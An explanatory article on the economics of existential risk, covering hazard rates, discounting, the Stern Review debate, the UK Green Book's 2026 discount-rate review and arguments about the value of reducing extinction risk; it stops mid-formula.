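# The economics of existential risk, growth and patient philanthropy

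## What ideas do economists use to study extinction, growth and giving over time?

The economics of existential risk applies growth theory, discounting and public economics to the possibility that civilization could end. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Economists study how much a society should give up to make such an event less likely, whether economic growth raises or lowers the danger, and how artificial intelligence (AI) might change growth itself. Related work on patient philanthropy studies donors who could give money now or invest it and give more later. The two subjects share tools because both involve trade-offs between the present and a future that may be much richer or may not arrive.

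Much of this work came out of the Global Priorities Institute at the University of Oxford, which closed at the end of July 2025. The publication list in the institute's *History of GPI* includes papers by affiliates as well as staff. The affiliates include Philip Trammell, who has written on both existential risk and patient philanthropy, and Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford whose paper on AI and extinction also appeared in a journal of the American Economic Association. The institute's circle therefore overlapped with mainstream growth economics. Trammell now works at Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, and with Jones at Stanford, according to his Epoch AI staff profile, *Phil Trammell*.

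### The hazard rate and the chance of survival

The hazard rate, written δ, is the probability per year of an existential catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. If it stands at 1% every year, the chance of getting through one year is about 99%, through two years about 98%, and so on. Economists usually let time run continuously, which turns this repeated multiplication into an exponential. The probability of surviving to date t is

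S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds),

or, in words, e raised to minus the sum of all the hazard rates between now and t. At a steady 1% for 40 years the sum is 0.4, and the chance of survival is about 67%. Over a century the sum is 1 and the chance is 37%. Over a thousand years it is about 1 in 22,000.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the sum of the hazard rate over all future time cumulative risk. A constant rate, however small, adds up to infinity, so a catastrophe must come eventually. If the rate falls fast enough, the sum is finite and a catastrophe may never come. For example, if the rate starts at 1% per year and shrinks by 2% of itself each year, the sum is 0.01/0.02, or 0.5, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 61%. A rate that halved each time the elapsed time doubled would fall too slowly, and its sum would still be infinite.

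Natural dangers have a long record. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on past natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammals, that puts the natural hazard rate below one in 870,000 per year. At that rate, humanity would have about a 99% chance of lasting another 10,000 years. Human-made dangers, such as engineered pathogens, have no comparable record, and economists' numbers for them are much less reliable. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) tries hazard rates of 1% and 2% a year for advanced AI and states openly that he made them up.

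### Utility and its curvature

Economists need a common scale to compare a risk of losing everything with a gain in living standards. They use utility, a number for how good a year of life is for the person living it. In these models, utility depends on consumption, the goods and services that the person uses. In most of them, the value of one extra unit of consumption (marginal utility) equals c^(−γ), where c is consumption and γ is the curvature of utility. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value to them of an extra dollar if γ = 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ = 2.

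Adding up these marginal values gives total utility:

u(c) = ū + log c if γ = 1, and u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) otherwise.

The constant ū matters only when a comparison involves death. Under logarithmic utility (γ = 1), every doubling of consumption adds about 0.69 to utility, so utility grows slowly but without limit. With γ = 2, utility is ū − 1/c. If today's consumption is 1, the first doubling adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, and an endless series of doublings would add only 1 in total. Utility therefore has a ceiling of ū, as it does for every γ above 1.

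Estimates of γ fall on both sides of the range where this matters. In *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, Groom and Maddison (2018) used four methods, including one based on income tax and one on insurance, and reached a central estimate of 1.5. Their confidence interval excluded 1, then the value in official British guidance. In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. After correcting for publication bias, the tendency for some results to be published more readily than others, they found an average of 1 in economics contexts and between 2 and 7 in finance.

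Part of the disagreement may come from using one number to represent several attitudes. In the standard formula, γ determines how much people dislike gambles, how readily they shift consumption from one year to another, and how much more a dollar is worth to a poor person than to a rich one. People need not have the same curvature for all three. Elminejad and colleagues used only studies that separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to timing, so their averages are better evidence about gambles than about discounting. All such estimates also come from levels of consumption that people have experienced, so the ceiling is an extrapolation.

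### What a year of life is worth

Much of economics can ignore ū because adding a constant to utility doesn't change anyone's choice between spending and saving. But extinction kills the consumers, so here the model also needs a utility for being dead. Economists set it at zero, though this choice is arbitrary and Jones notes that any other number would do. The results depend on how far the utility of an ordinary year of life exceeds the utility of being dead. When γ is above 1, the consumption term in the formula is negative, so without a large enough ū everyone in the model would prefer to be dead.

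The usual evidence on that distance comes from wages, since workers tend to want extra pay for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each accept an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of dying for an additional $1,000, together they receive $10 million and, on average, one of them dies. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life. Jones uses roughly this figure for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, or $250,000 per year of remaining life. Consumption per person in his calculation is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption.

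The value of a life-year is v = u(c)/(u′(c)·c), where u(c) is the utility of being alive for a year with consumption c. Dividing by marginal utility, u′(c), converts that utility into dollars, and dividing by c makes it a multiple of consumption. The multiple is above 1 because a person values the first things they buy, such as food, far more than the last, and losing a year means losing all of them.

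The multiple of 6 is a rounded working figure. In *Population and Welfare*, Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025) start from an official American value of $7.4 million per life and consumption of $38,000 in 2006, and get 4.87. Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), keeps the $10 million but uses consumption of $56,000. A remaining life is then worth about 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 for each of 40 years. Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, cites a 2024 figure of $13.7 million from the US Department of Transportation. Spread over 40 years and divided by $56,000, that figure again gives a multiple of about 6.

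If v is set at 6 for today, ū is 6 under logarithmic utility and 7 when γ = 2. In the second case, an average American already has a utility of 6 out of a possible 7, so infinite wealth would improve each year of life by only a sixth.

| Consumption (today = 1) | Utility with γ = 1 (equal here to the value of a life-year) | Utility with γ = 2 | Value of a life-year with γ = 2, in years of consumption |
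|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 13 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 6.75 | 27 |
| 8 | 8.1 | 6.88 | 55 |
| Without limit | Without limit | Approaches 7 | Without limit |

Many results in this literature depend on the last column. As people get richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they lose more by dying a year earlier, so they should be willing to give up a larger share of their income for safety. Hall and Jones used the same mechanism to explain American health spending, which rose from 5.2% of the country's resources in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000.

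Direct evidence on whether the multiple rises with income is mixed. Adhami and colleagues show it rising in the United States from just under 2 in 1820 to nearly 5 in 2019, but they calculate that path from the logarithmic formula and the single 2006 figure. Trammell compares two conflicting sets of estimates. Costa and Kahn's figures for young American men between 1940 and 1980 imply that the value of a life grew faster than consumption, as it should if γ is above 1. Viscusi and Aldy argue that the value of a life rises by only 0.5 to 0.6% when consumption rises by 1%, which would mean the multiple falls as people get richer.

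Trammell also doubts that one fixed utility curve can hold over long periods. He argues that a typical person would be worse off with unlimited amounts of everything on sale in London in 1500 than with a sufficient amount of what was on sale there in 2025. New products can therefore raise the upper limit on utility. If he is right, a model with bounded utility is most reliable over periods when the range of goods changes little, and much less reliable for a distant or technologically transformed future.

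### The social planner and the Ramsey rule

Most of these models use a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who controls all of the economy's resources and picks the path with the highest expected welfare. In the simplest version, welfare in a given year is the number of people alive multiplied by the utility of each. The planner multiplies each year's welfare by S(t), the probability that anyone is still alive in year t, discounts it for its distance in time, and adds up the results.

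No such planner exists, but the idea gives economists a benchmark to compare with what governments, companies and donors do. It also carries ethical assumptions that are easy to miss. The planner in Jones's AI model treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of extinction, because each person faces the same risk of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the extinction risk worse, and that this could justify more caution than his model recommends.

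Pure time preference, ρ, is the rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. Some economists think that a planner should have almost none, and the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of climate economics, used a small rate mainly to allow for extinction. But even a planner with no pure time preference has reason to value a future dollar less than a present one, because people will probably be richer by then.

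The Ramsey rule, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, combines the two considerations. Consider a planner who could save one more dollar for a year at a rate of return r. Welfare next year counts for ρ less than welfare now. Consumption per person will also have grown by g, and since each 1% of growth lowers the value of an extra dollar by γ%, next year's dollar does γg less good. Saving is worthwhile as long as the return more than makes up for both losses, and the planner should stop at the point where

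r = ρ + γg.

With pure time preference of 1%, growth of 2% and γ = 1.5, the required return is 4%. It would be 3% with γ = 1 and 5% with γ = 2. Over long periods, these differences have a very large effect on present value. With continuous compounding, a benefit of $1 million a century from now is worth about $50,000 today at 3%, $18,000 at 4% and $7,000 at 5%.

A higher γ, which means more sharply curved utility, makes a rich society more protective of its survival, but it also makes the present generation less willing to give up consumption for descendants who will be better off anyway. A value of γ chosen for one of these settings can easily give wrong results in the other.

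Some economists treat the rule as a description of markets, connecting interest rates to people's impatience and to the growth they expect. Others use it to set the social discount rate, the yearly rate at which a government marks down future costs and benefits measured in money. The rule also gives donors a reason to wait. Suppose the market return is 4%, with 1 percentage point coming from households' pure time preference, as in the example above. A donor with no pure time preference who faces the same growth and curvature needs a return of only 3% to break even by investing. The extra percentage point is the basic case for patient philanthropy, before allowing for the ways a fund can fail.

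### Where growth comes from

The Ramsey rule takes the growth rate g as given. Growth economists trace it to ideas, by which they mean designs, recipes and methods of every kind. Two factories cannot use the same machine at once, but any number of them can use the same design, so a larger stock of ideas can make a whole economy more productive. New ideas come from researchers, who build on the ideas that already exist. A common way to write this is

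growth rate of ideas = constant × R/A^β,

where R is the number of researchers, A is the stock of ideas and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep growth going at a steady rate for ever. If β is 2, then each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes four times as many researchers to maintain the same growth rate. Growth in ideas then settles at the growth rate of the research workforce divided by β: researchers whose numbers rise by 4% a year produce growth of 2%.

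AI matters so much to growth economists because the supply of human researchers depends on population and education, neither of which can expand very fast. Jones reckons that growth of 10% a year, against the American average of about 2%, would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now, or 20% a year instead of 4% in the example. That is hard to imagine with people but perhaps possible with machines that can do research. Research may also be limited by experiments that have to run one after another, which extra researchers, human or artificial, would do little to speed up. Trammell is studying how far research depends on such experiments, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

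Economists also link growth to survival. In the simplest of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models, the hazard rate, δ, depends only on the level of technology. A given level may include the ability both to engineer pathogens and to detect new diseases and make vaccines against them, so δ can rise or fall as technology advances, depending on whether the dangerous or the protective changes have the larger effect.

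## Should the chance of extinction count in the discount rate?

Suppose that the hazard rate is constant and that no policy can change it. The chance of survival to year t is then e^(−δt), and a planner with no pure time preference maximises

expected welfare = ∫₀^∞ e^(−δt) N(t) u(c(t)) dt,

where N(t) is the number of people alive in year t if no catastrophe has happened. Now take a second planner, who is certain that humanity will last for ever but cares less about people the later they live. This planner uses e^(−ρt) instead. If ρ and δ are the same number, the two planners rank all policies in the same order. A planner with both motives adds the two rates together, and the Ramsey rule becomes r = ρ + δ + γg.

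Their reasons are different, though. At a rate of 1%, the second planner gives a life saved in a century 37% of the weight of a life saved today, even if the future person is certain to exist. The first planner gives both lives full weight but thinks the later person has only a 37% chance of existing. If new evidence showed that extinction was less likely, the first planner would lower the rate, but the second would have no reason to change it.

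The mathematics comes from work on individual lifespans. In *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965), Menahem Yaari studied a person who does not know when they will die. Averaging over the possible dates of death multiplies the utility of each future year by the chance of surviving to that year. Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal applied the argument to society in 1979. *Discounting climate change* (Dasgupta 2008) explains that they combined it with John Harsanyi's theory of justice, in which a rational person chooses between policies without knowing which generation they will belong to. If society faces a constant hazard rate, that person should maximise the discounted sum above.

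Philosophers have mostly objected to using the discount rate to account for the chance of extinction. Derek Parfit called such a rate a "probabilistic discount rate" and distinguished it from discounting for the passage of time alone. He and Tyler Cowen argued in 1992 that it is a mistake to discount for time rather than for probability, and John Broome made a similar argument. Forecasts do not become less reliable by the same percentage every year, and some distant effects are more certain than some near ones. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, replies that we need not choose between time and probability, because a discount rate is a convenient way to account for a probability that shrinks at a steady rate. Parfit and Mintz-Woo agree that extinction would eliminate a policy's later benefits, but they disagree about whether that possibility belongs in the discount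 rate or in the forecast of benefits.

### The Stern Review and its critics

Nicholas Stern and his team brought the argument into climate policy. They held that the possibility of extinction was the only sound ethical reason to give less weight to future welfare, and they set the hazard rate, δ, at 0.1% per year. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving for a century, a 37% chance of surviving for 1,000 years and a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving for 10,000 years. The average time to extinction is 1/δ, or 1,000 years.

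Stern's team also assumed logarithmic utility (γ = 1) and growth in consumption of about 1.3% a year, which gave a discount rate of 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4%. William Nordhaus, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, used pure time preference of 1.5%, a γ of 2 and growth of about 2%, which gives about 5.5%. Martin Weitzman of Harvard suggested 2 for all three numbers, which gives 6%. Preventing $1 million of climate damage 100 years from now is worth about $247,000 today at Stern's rate, $4,100 at Nordhaus's and $2,500 at Weitzman's.

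Extinction contributes very little to this gap. Without it, Stern's rate would have been 1.3%. His rate was low because he included no pure time preference apart from extinction risk and chose a low γ. Dasgupta similarly argues that the Review's call for strong, immediate action follows from its two ethical parameters and depends little on new climate science.

Nordhaus objected that Stern's rate was far below the returns people earn on investments. He illustrated the problem with an imaginary flaw in the climate that would reduce consumption by 0.1% a year, starting in about two centuries and continuing forever. With logarithmic utility, the loss is 0.001 units of utility a year. Weighted by Stern's survival probabilities, the total loss is 0.001 × e^(−0.2)/0.001, or about 0.82. Giving up a share x of one year's consumption reduces utility by −log(1 − x), which reaches 0.82 when x is 56%.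 Stern's assumptions imply that people today should sacrifice up to 56% of a year's consumption to remove a flaw whose tiny effects begin in 200 years. With a rate of 1.5% instead of Stern's 0.1%, they should sacrifice up to about 0.33%.

The example is effective, but it depends heavily on the damage never ending. If the flaw lasted only a century, the justified sacrifice would fall from 56% to about 7.5%. Stern's defenders can also question whether market returns are the right standard, since people not yet born cannot trade and the returns reflect only the choices of people now alive. Weitzman shared Nordhaus's doubts about the discount rate but thought Stern might be right for the wrong reason, because a small chance of disastrous warming could justify strong action even at a higher rate.

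Dasgupta had no quarrel with Stern's near-zero pure time preference. His complaint was that γ = 1 shows too little concern for inequality between generations. In a simple economy where capital earns a constant return r and all growth comes from saving, the planner should save a share of income equal to

(r − δ)/(γr).

With a return of 4% and Stern's other numbers, the formula gives a savings rate of 97.5%, which would leave the present generation with almost nothing. The rate falls to 49% with γ = 2 and to 33% with γ = 3. Kenneth Arrow's objection to giving all generations equal weight rests on the same formula, which implies that people should save two-thirds of their income if the hazard rate is zero and γ is 1.5. Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020), a review by an economics consultancy, cites Dasgupta for values of γ between 1.5 and 3. These savings rates are extreme partly because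 the model is simple. If technology also makes later generations richer, the planner has less reason to save for them.

### What experts recommend

The dispute led economists to ask how widely their colleagues shared each position. In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed more than 200 experts who had published on discounting. Among the 180 who gave a figure for pure time preference, the median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1%, and the most common answer was zero. The median for the overall discount rate was 2%, which more than three-quarters of the experts found acceptable. Weitzman had earlier asked 2,160 economists for a single rate to apply to climate projects, without asking them to divide it into components, and found a median of 3%.

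It is hard to tell what the 0.5% means because, as Oxera points out, Drupp and colleagues did not separate pure time preference from catastrophic risk. An impatient economist who never thought about extinction could have given the same answer as a perfectly patient one who put the hazard rate at 0.5%. Oxera also cites a statement by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that most economists favour zero. The survey does not support this, since a median of 0.5% means that at least half of the experts answered 0.5% or more, but some of them may have been thinking of extinction.

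Nesje, Drupp and colleagues later put similar questions to philosophers and reported their main result in the title of their 2023 paper, *Philosophers and Economists Agree on Climate Policy Paths but for Different Reasons*. Agreement on a policy, or on a final discount rate, is therefore weak evidence of agreement on pure time preference.

### Is 0.1% a reasonable estimate?

Stern's team assumed the 0.1% rate rather than estimating it from data. They admitted that it seemed high, and that if it had always applied, humanity would be remarkably lucky to have lasted this long.

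The historical record supports that doubt. In *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimated a limit on the natural extinction rate from the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. If the rate were 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long would be about 10%, so the true rate is probably lower. The same reasoning applied to the whole genus *Homo*, with a record of about two million years, gives the bound of 1 in 870,000 that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use. The record could be misleadingly reassuring because only a species that has survived can examine its own history, but they concluded that this bias was unlikely to change the bounds from their 2019 paper much. At Stern's 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−200), or less than 1 in 10^86.

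Stern's figure therefore makes sense only as an estimate of human-made risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 6, which corresponds to −log(5/6)/100, or about 0.18% per year. He attributes nearly all of this to new technology, with 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, compared with 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together. These are his personal judgments, and they cover a permanent collapse of civilization and a permanent dystopia as well as extinction. Oxera rounds his figure to 0.2% and treats it as the chance of complete extinction. That reading is too narrow, because people living in a dystopia might still benefit from a project such as a sea wall.

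Forecasters have given lower estimates. Karger and colleagues, in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) tried to persuade each other about the dangers. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, a gap that months of discussion did little to close.

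| Source | What the estimate covers | Hazard rate per year | Chance of surviving a century at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Natural extinction | Below 0.0001% (rounded) | Above 99.98% |
| Karger and colleagues, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 99% |
| Karger and colleagues, specialists | Extinction by 2100 | 0.08% | 92% |
| Stern Review | Extinction (assumed) | 0.1% | 90% |
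| Ord | Existential catastrophe in the next century | 0.18% | 83% |

Stern's figure is near the top of this range but is not an outlier. The choice of rate makes little difference to most public projects. Replacing 0.1% with 0.18%, for example, lowers the value of a benefit 50 years away by about 4%. But the choice greatly changes the value of effects that last for ever. If the natural bound were the whole hazard rate, the average time to extinction would be at least 870,000 years instead of 1,000, and the sacrifice in Nordhaus's example would be almost the entire year's consumption. Extending any of the figures for human-made risk over such periods also requires assuming that the danger will stay at the same level indefinitely, which none of the forecasters assumed.

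### The British Treasury's catastrophe term

The Green Book, the UK government's manual for appraising public projects, has used a much larger number. Its standard discount rate of 3.5% included 1% for "catastrophic risk". If that 1% were the annual risk of extinction, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a century. But in HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, the 1% also covers events such as natural disasters that disrupt a project, and it includes a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with people's incomes.

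The Treasury commissioned an independent review of the rate in December 2025. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) found that the existing guidance combined existential risk, the risk of individual death and the risk of obsolescence in L without specifying how much each contributed. It recommended keeping the 1% but redefining it.

| Component | Old rate | Rate recommended in 2026 |
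|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Curvature × growth | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
| Rare economic disasters | None | −0.5% |
| Adjustment towards market rates, surveys and foreign guidance | None | +0.125% |
| L | 1%, for catastrophic and systemic risk | 1%, for systematic risk only |
| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

Systematic risk is the tendency of a project's benefits to rise and fall with the economy. A new railway, for example, carries more passengers in a boom, when people are richer and an extra pound is worth less to them. Its benefits are therefore worth less than guaranteed benefits of the same average size, and a higher discount rate is one way to allow for this.

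Freeman and Groom's formula has no term for the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit. Its disaster term lowers the discount rate, whereas an extinction term would raise it, because extinction destroys the benefit along with everyone who could have used it. A disaster that leaves survivors makes them poorer, so any benefit that still reaches them is worth more. Oxera's suggestion that a higher risk of catastrophe should intuitively raise the discount rate is true only if the catastrophe also destroys the project's benefits.

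The difference is largest for projects designed for bad times. For pandemic preparedness and defences against the worst terrorist attacks, Freeman and Groom recommend a rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. Both rates fall for benefits more than 30 years away, mainly because long-run growth is uncertain. Under their schedules, £1 million of benefits a century from now is worth about £78,000 today if it comes from an ordinary project and £339,000 if it comes from a protective one. Beyond 125 years, they would drop the standard schedule and ask officials to analyse the effects on welfare directly.

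The government has adopted the lower headline rate of 3%. The University of York (2026), where Freeman is a professor, reported in November that Chancellor John Healey had confirmed the cut in his Budget and that ministers had accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

Oxera had earlier shown that the rate could be 2.45% if L covered only extinction, assuming no pure time preference, a hazard rate of 0.2%, a γ of 1.5 and growth of 1.5%. The consultancy offered this as one defensible option, since economists who rely on market evidence would add a larger premium for systematic risk.

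### Which benefits should the term apply to?

An allowance for extinction applies to nearly every project, because almost all public benefits require living people. Other hazards affect only some projects, such as a better treatment replacing a drug or a town shrinking until it no longer needs its new school. These events end a project's benefits just as extinction would, and any with a constant yearly probability enters the sum in the same way.

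Mintz-Woo generalises from this similarity and would allow analysts to discount for an event that meets two conditions: its cause lies outside their model, and once it has happened, the choice between policies no longer makes any difference. Extinction usually meets both, as does a war that destroys a dam and everything the dam was protecting. An ordinary recession fails the second condition, because the policy still affects people's lives afterwards. Extinction fails the first when analysts are evaluating a programme to deflect asteroids, because the programme is meant to change the chance of extinction.

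Mintz-Woo's main practical argument is that analysts can then leave these events out of their models and do not have to decide how good or bad the world would be afterwards. But his rule still requires a separate rate for each set of policies, and a government that applies one allowance to everything can make large errors. Suppose a flood barrier and a computer system each produce benefits of £1 million a year while they last, and the discount rate before any allowance for such events is 2%. Only extinction could make the barrier useless, while the computer system also has a 10% chance of becoming obsolete each year. With Stern's 0.1% for extinction, the barrier's benefits are worth £1 million/0.021, or about £48 million, and the computer system's are worth £1 million/0.121, or about £8 million. A uniform allowance of 1% would value both at £33 million, which is 30% too low for the barrier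 and four times the correct value for the computer system.

Freeman and Groom avoid this problem by moving obsolescence from the discount rate to the forecast of each project's benefits. They also leave out the risk that individual beneficiaries will die. That makes sense for a hospital, which will have other patients, but a pension scheme for particular people would need to include their chances of survival in its forecast.

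## What if the extinction rate is uncertain, or can be changed?

Discounting at Stern's fixed rate of 0.1% treats the danger as known, but the estimates of human-made risk above differ by more than a factor of ten. Averaging those estimates and discounting at the result gives far too little weight to the distant future.

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, explained the mistake for interest rates. A planner who doesn't know the right rate should average the discount factors, meaning the present values of a future dollar under each possible rate, and not the rates themselves. For extinction, the discount factor is the probability of survival. If the hazard rate has probability p₁ of being δ₁ for ever, probability p₂ of being δ₂ for ever, and so on, then

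chance of survival to year t = Σ pⱼ e^(−δⱼt),

effective hazard rate in year t = Σ pⱼ δⱼ e^(−δⱼt) / Σ pⱼ e^(−δⱼt).

The second formula averages the possible rates, weighting each by the probability that it is the true one and that humanity is still alive. Suppose the hazard rate is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% a year. The effective rate starts at the simple average, 0.505%. After 500 years, the chance of having survived is about 95% at the lower rate and 0.7% at the higher one. People alive then can be more than 99% sure that the lower rate is the true one, and their effective rate is about 0.017%.

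| Years from now | Chance of being in the safer world, given survival | Effective hazard rate per year | Chance of surviving this long | The same chance at a fixed 0.505% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.505% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 73% | 0.278% | 68% | 60% |
| 200 | 88% | 0.130% | 56% | 36% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.017% | 48% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.010% | 45% | 0.6% |

The effective rate falls only because survival is evidence that we are in the safer world, and neither world becomes safer over time. Averaging the two extinction rates gives humanity an expected survival time of about 200 years, while averaging the expected survival times in the two worlds gives 5,050 years.

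The argument requires the unknown rate to persist over time. If one of the two rates were chosen at random each year, surviving for a long time would provide no evidence about the next year's rate, and the effective rate would stay close to 0.5%. Weitzman considers an intermediate case, in which rates drift back very slowly towards a known average. His result then holds for centuries but fails over millennia.

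Governments already use the interest-rate version. Britain and France apply discount rates that fall over time, a method that Cropper, Freeman and colleagues trace to Weitzman in *Declining Discount Rates* (2014). Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that a planner who averages values at the future date, instead of present values, gets the opposite result: the effective rate rises towards the highest possible one. Most economists in the debate came to accept something like Weitzman's conclusion, though they still disagree about the reasons. The extinction version avoids this dispute because averaging the survival probabilities is the correct way to calculate the overall chance of survival.

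### How safe could the future become?

Ord uses this argument in *The Precipice*. He would discount future welfare only for the hazard rate, which he expects to vary over time. Since we don't know that rate, he recommends discounting the long-term future as if we lived in the safest world we find plausible. This rule describes how quickly value shrinks from one distant century to the next. The total value still has to reflect the probability that we live in that world, which is one half in the example above.

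Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, makes a related objection to the Stern Review. A fixed extinction rate conveniently keeps the value of the future finite, but it assumes certainty that the danger will never fade. At Stern's rate, humanity would have almost no chance of lasting another 10,000 years, although agriculture is already about that old. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (a website about how to do the most good), suggests giving equal weight to Stern's rate and to one a tenth as large, which raises the chance of surviving 10,000 years to about 18%.

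Shulman mainly disputes *The discount rate is not zero*, another essay on the forum. It argues that the long-run hazard rate will stay well above zero because old threats linger, new ones keep appearing and dangerous technologies become easier to obtain. It estimates that humanity can expect to last another 8,200 years. Shulman replies that a surviving civilization could probably make itself very safe within a few centuries. It could detect and block new diseases cheaply, spread into space, and use trustworthy AI to enforce treaties and stop hostile AI. He puts the risk in such a state at about one in a million per century, leaving aside exotic possibilities such as the end of a simulated universe.

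At that rate, civilization would last 100 million years on average. An overall expectation of only 8,200 years would then require the chance of ever reaching such a state to be below about 1 in 12,000. Shulman thinks the chance is above a half, and nobody has good grounds to be that certain he is wrong. But his one in a million is very low, at roughly a hundredth of the upper bound on natural risk alone. It would require future technology to remove nearly all natural danger and add almost none of its own. Another participant in the discussion thought that attacks by misaligned AI could by themselves keep the risk at 1 to 5% per century.

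### When more danger justifies more effort

So far, we have assumed that planners cannot reduce the hazard rate. In *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (2016), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng considers what changes when they can. The more likely a bushfire is to destroy your house, the less sense it makes to redecorate, but the more willing you may be to clear the surrounding vegetation. Similarly, a higher hazard rate makes ordinary investments in the future less attractive but gives people more reason to invest in safety.

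Ng thinks climate economists have concentrated too much on the first kind of investment. In *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare* (2018), he calculates that $10,000 a year for ever, starting 200 years from now, is worth only $11.56 today at a discount rate of 5%. Such a rate may be reasonable for money, because people will be richer, but not for the chance of human survival. Ng would discount welfare at 0.01% a year or less. He compares growth of 1.5% a year with growth of 1.4% and strong environmental protection. After 300 years, people would be 87 times as rich as today with the faster growth and 65 times as rich with the slower. With logarithmic utility and a life-year worth six years of consumption today, the richer people's utility would be only about 3% higher. For that generation, the slower path would be better if it raised their chance of existing by more than 3%, for example from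 80% to 83%.

*Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, a Global Priorities Institute working paper, uses a combined model of the economy and the climate in which climate policy changes the probability of an early extinction. That probability affects the choice of policy more than the ordinary damage from warming does.

Ng also found that a higher probability of extinction can either raise or lower our willingness to reduce it. There are two opposing effects: a larger danger leaves more to remove, but it also makes the future benefits of removing it less certain. The condition for the first effect to win is easiest to see in a simple product. Let r be the probability of extinction this century and f the fraction of it that a policy removes. The policy raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r, so

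benefit of the policy = f × r × value of surviving this century.

A higher r increases the survival gain, f × r, but can lower the value of surviving. The benefit rises if that value falls by a smaller percentage than the survival gain increases. If the danger is confined to this century, the value of surviving doesn't fall, so more danger always justifies more effort. If every later century carries the same danger, a higher r does lower the value of surviving.

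### Why lasting danger reduces the benefit

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, examines the case of lasting danger with a model that he credits to Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the probability of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the world is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

Anyone who survives this century gains its value, v, and then faces the same prospects again, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r. A policy that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r, so its benefit is

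f × r × v/r = f × v.

The value of halving this century's risk doesn't depend on the level of risk. If risk is 20% per century, surviving this one is worth 5v, and halving its risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, for a gain of 0.5v. If risk is 2%, surviving is worth 50v, but halving the risk raises the chance by only 1 point, so the gain is again 0.5v. Eliminating this century's risk completely would be worth no more than v.

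Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, directs this result at people who hold two beliefs: that existential risk is very high, at around 20% this century, and that reducing it is astronomically more valuable than other good causes. In the simple model, the first belief doesn't support the second. Under other assumptions, the first belief weakens the case for the second. If a policy removes a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction of the risk, its benefit is a hundred times larger when risk is 0.2% than when it is 20%. Higher risk also lowers the benefit if later centuries are more valuable than this one, or if the policy reduces risk in every century to come.

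| Benefit of cutting risk by a tenth | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| This century only, all centuries equally valuable | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| This century only, century number n worth n × v | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| This century only, century number n worth n² × v | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Every century, all equally valuable | 0.56v | 5.6v | 56v |

These benefits can still be large, though they are not astronomical. With a population of 8 billion, v is 800 billion years of life. In the simple model, reducing this century's risk by one-trillionth of its level is worth less than one year of one person's life, which is consistent with Thorstad's argument against chasing tiny reductions. But removing 1% of the risk is worth 8 billion years of life, which could justify very large spending. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be valuable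 but argues that it must compete with other priorities, such as reducing poverty.

### If the danger is temporary

The argument changes if the high risk will end. Thorstad considers this possibility under the name "time of perils", an idea he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose risk is r per century for N centuries, including this one, and then falls permanently to a much lower level. Reaching safety is worth V, the expected value of all the safe centuries. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk now has a benefit of

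f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V.

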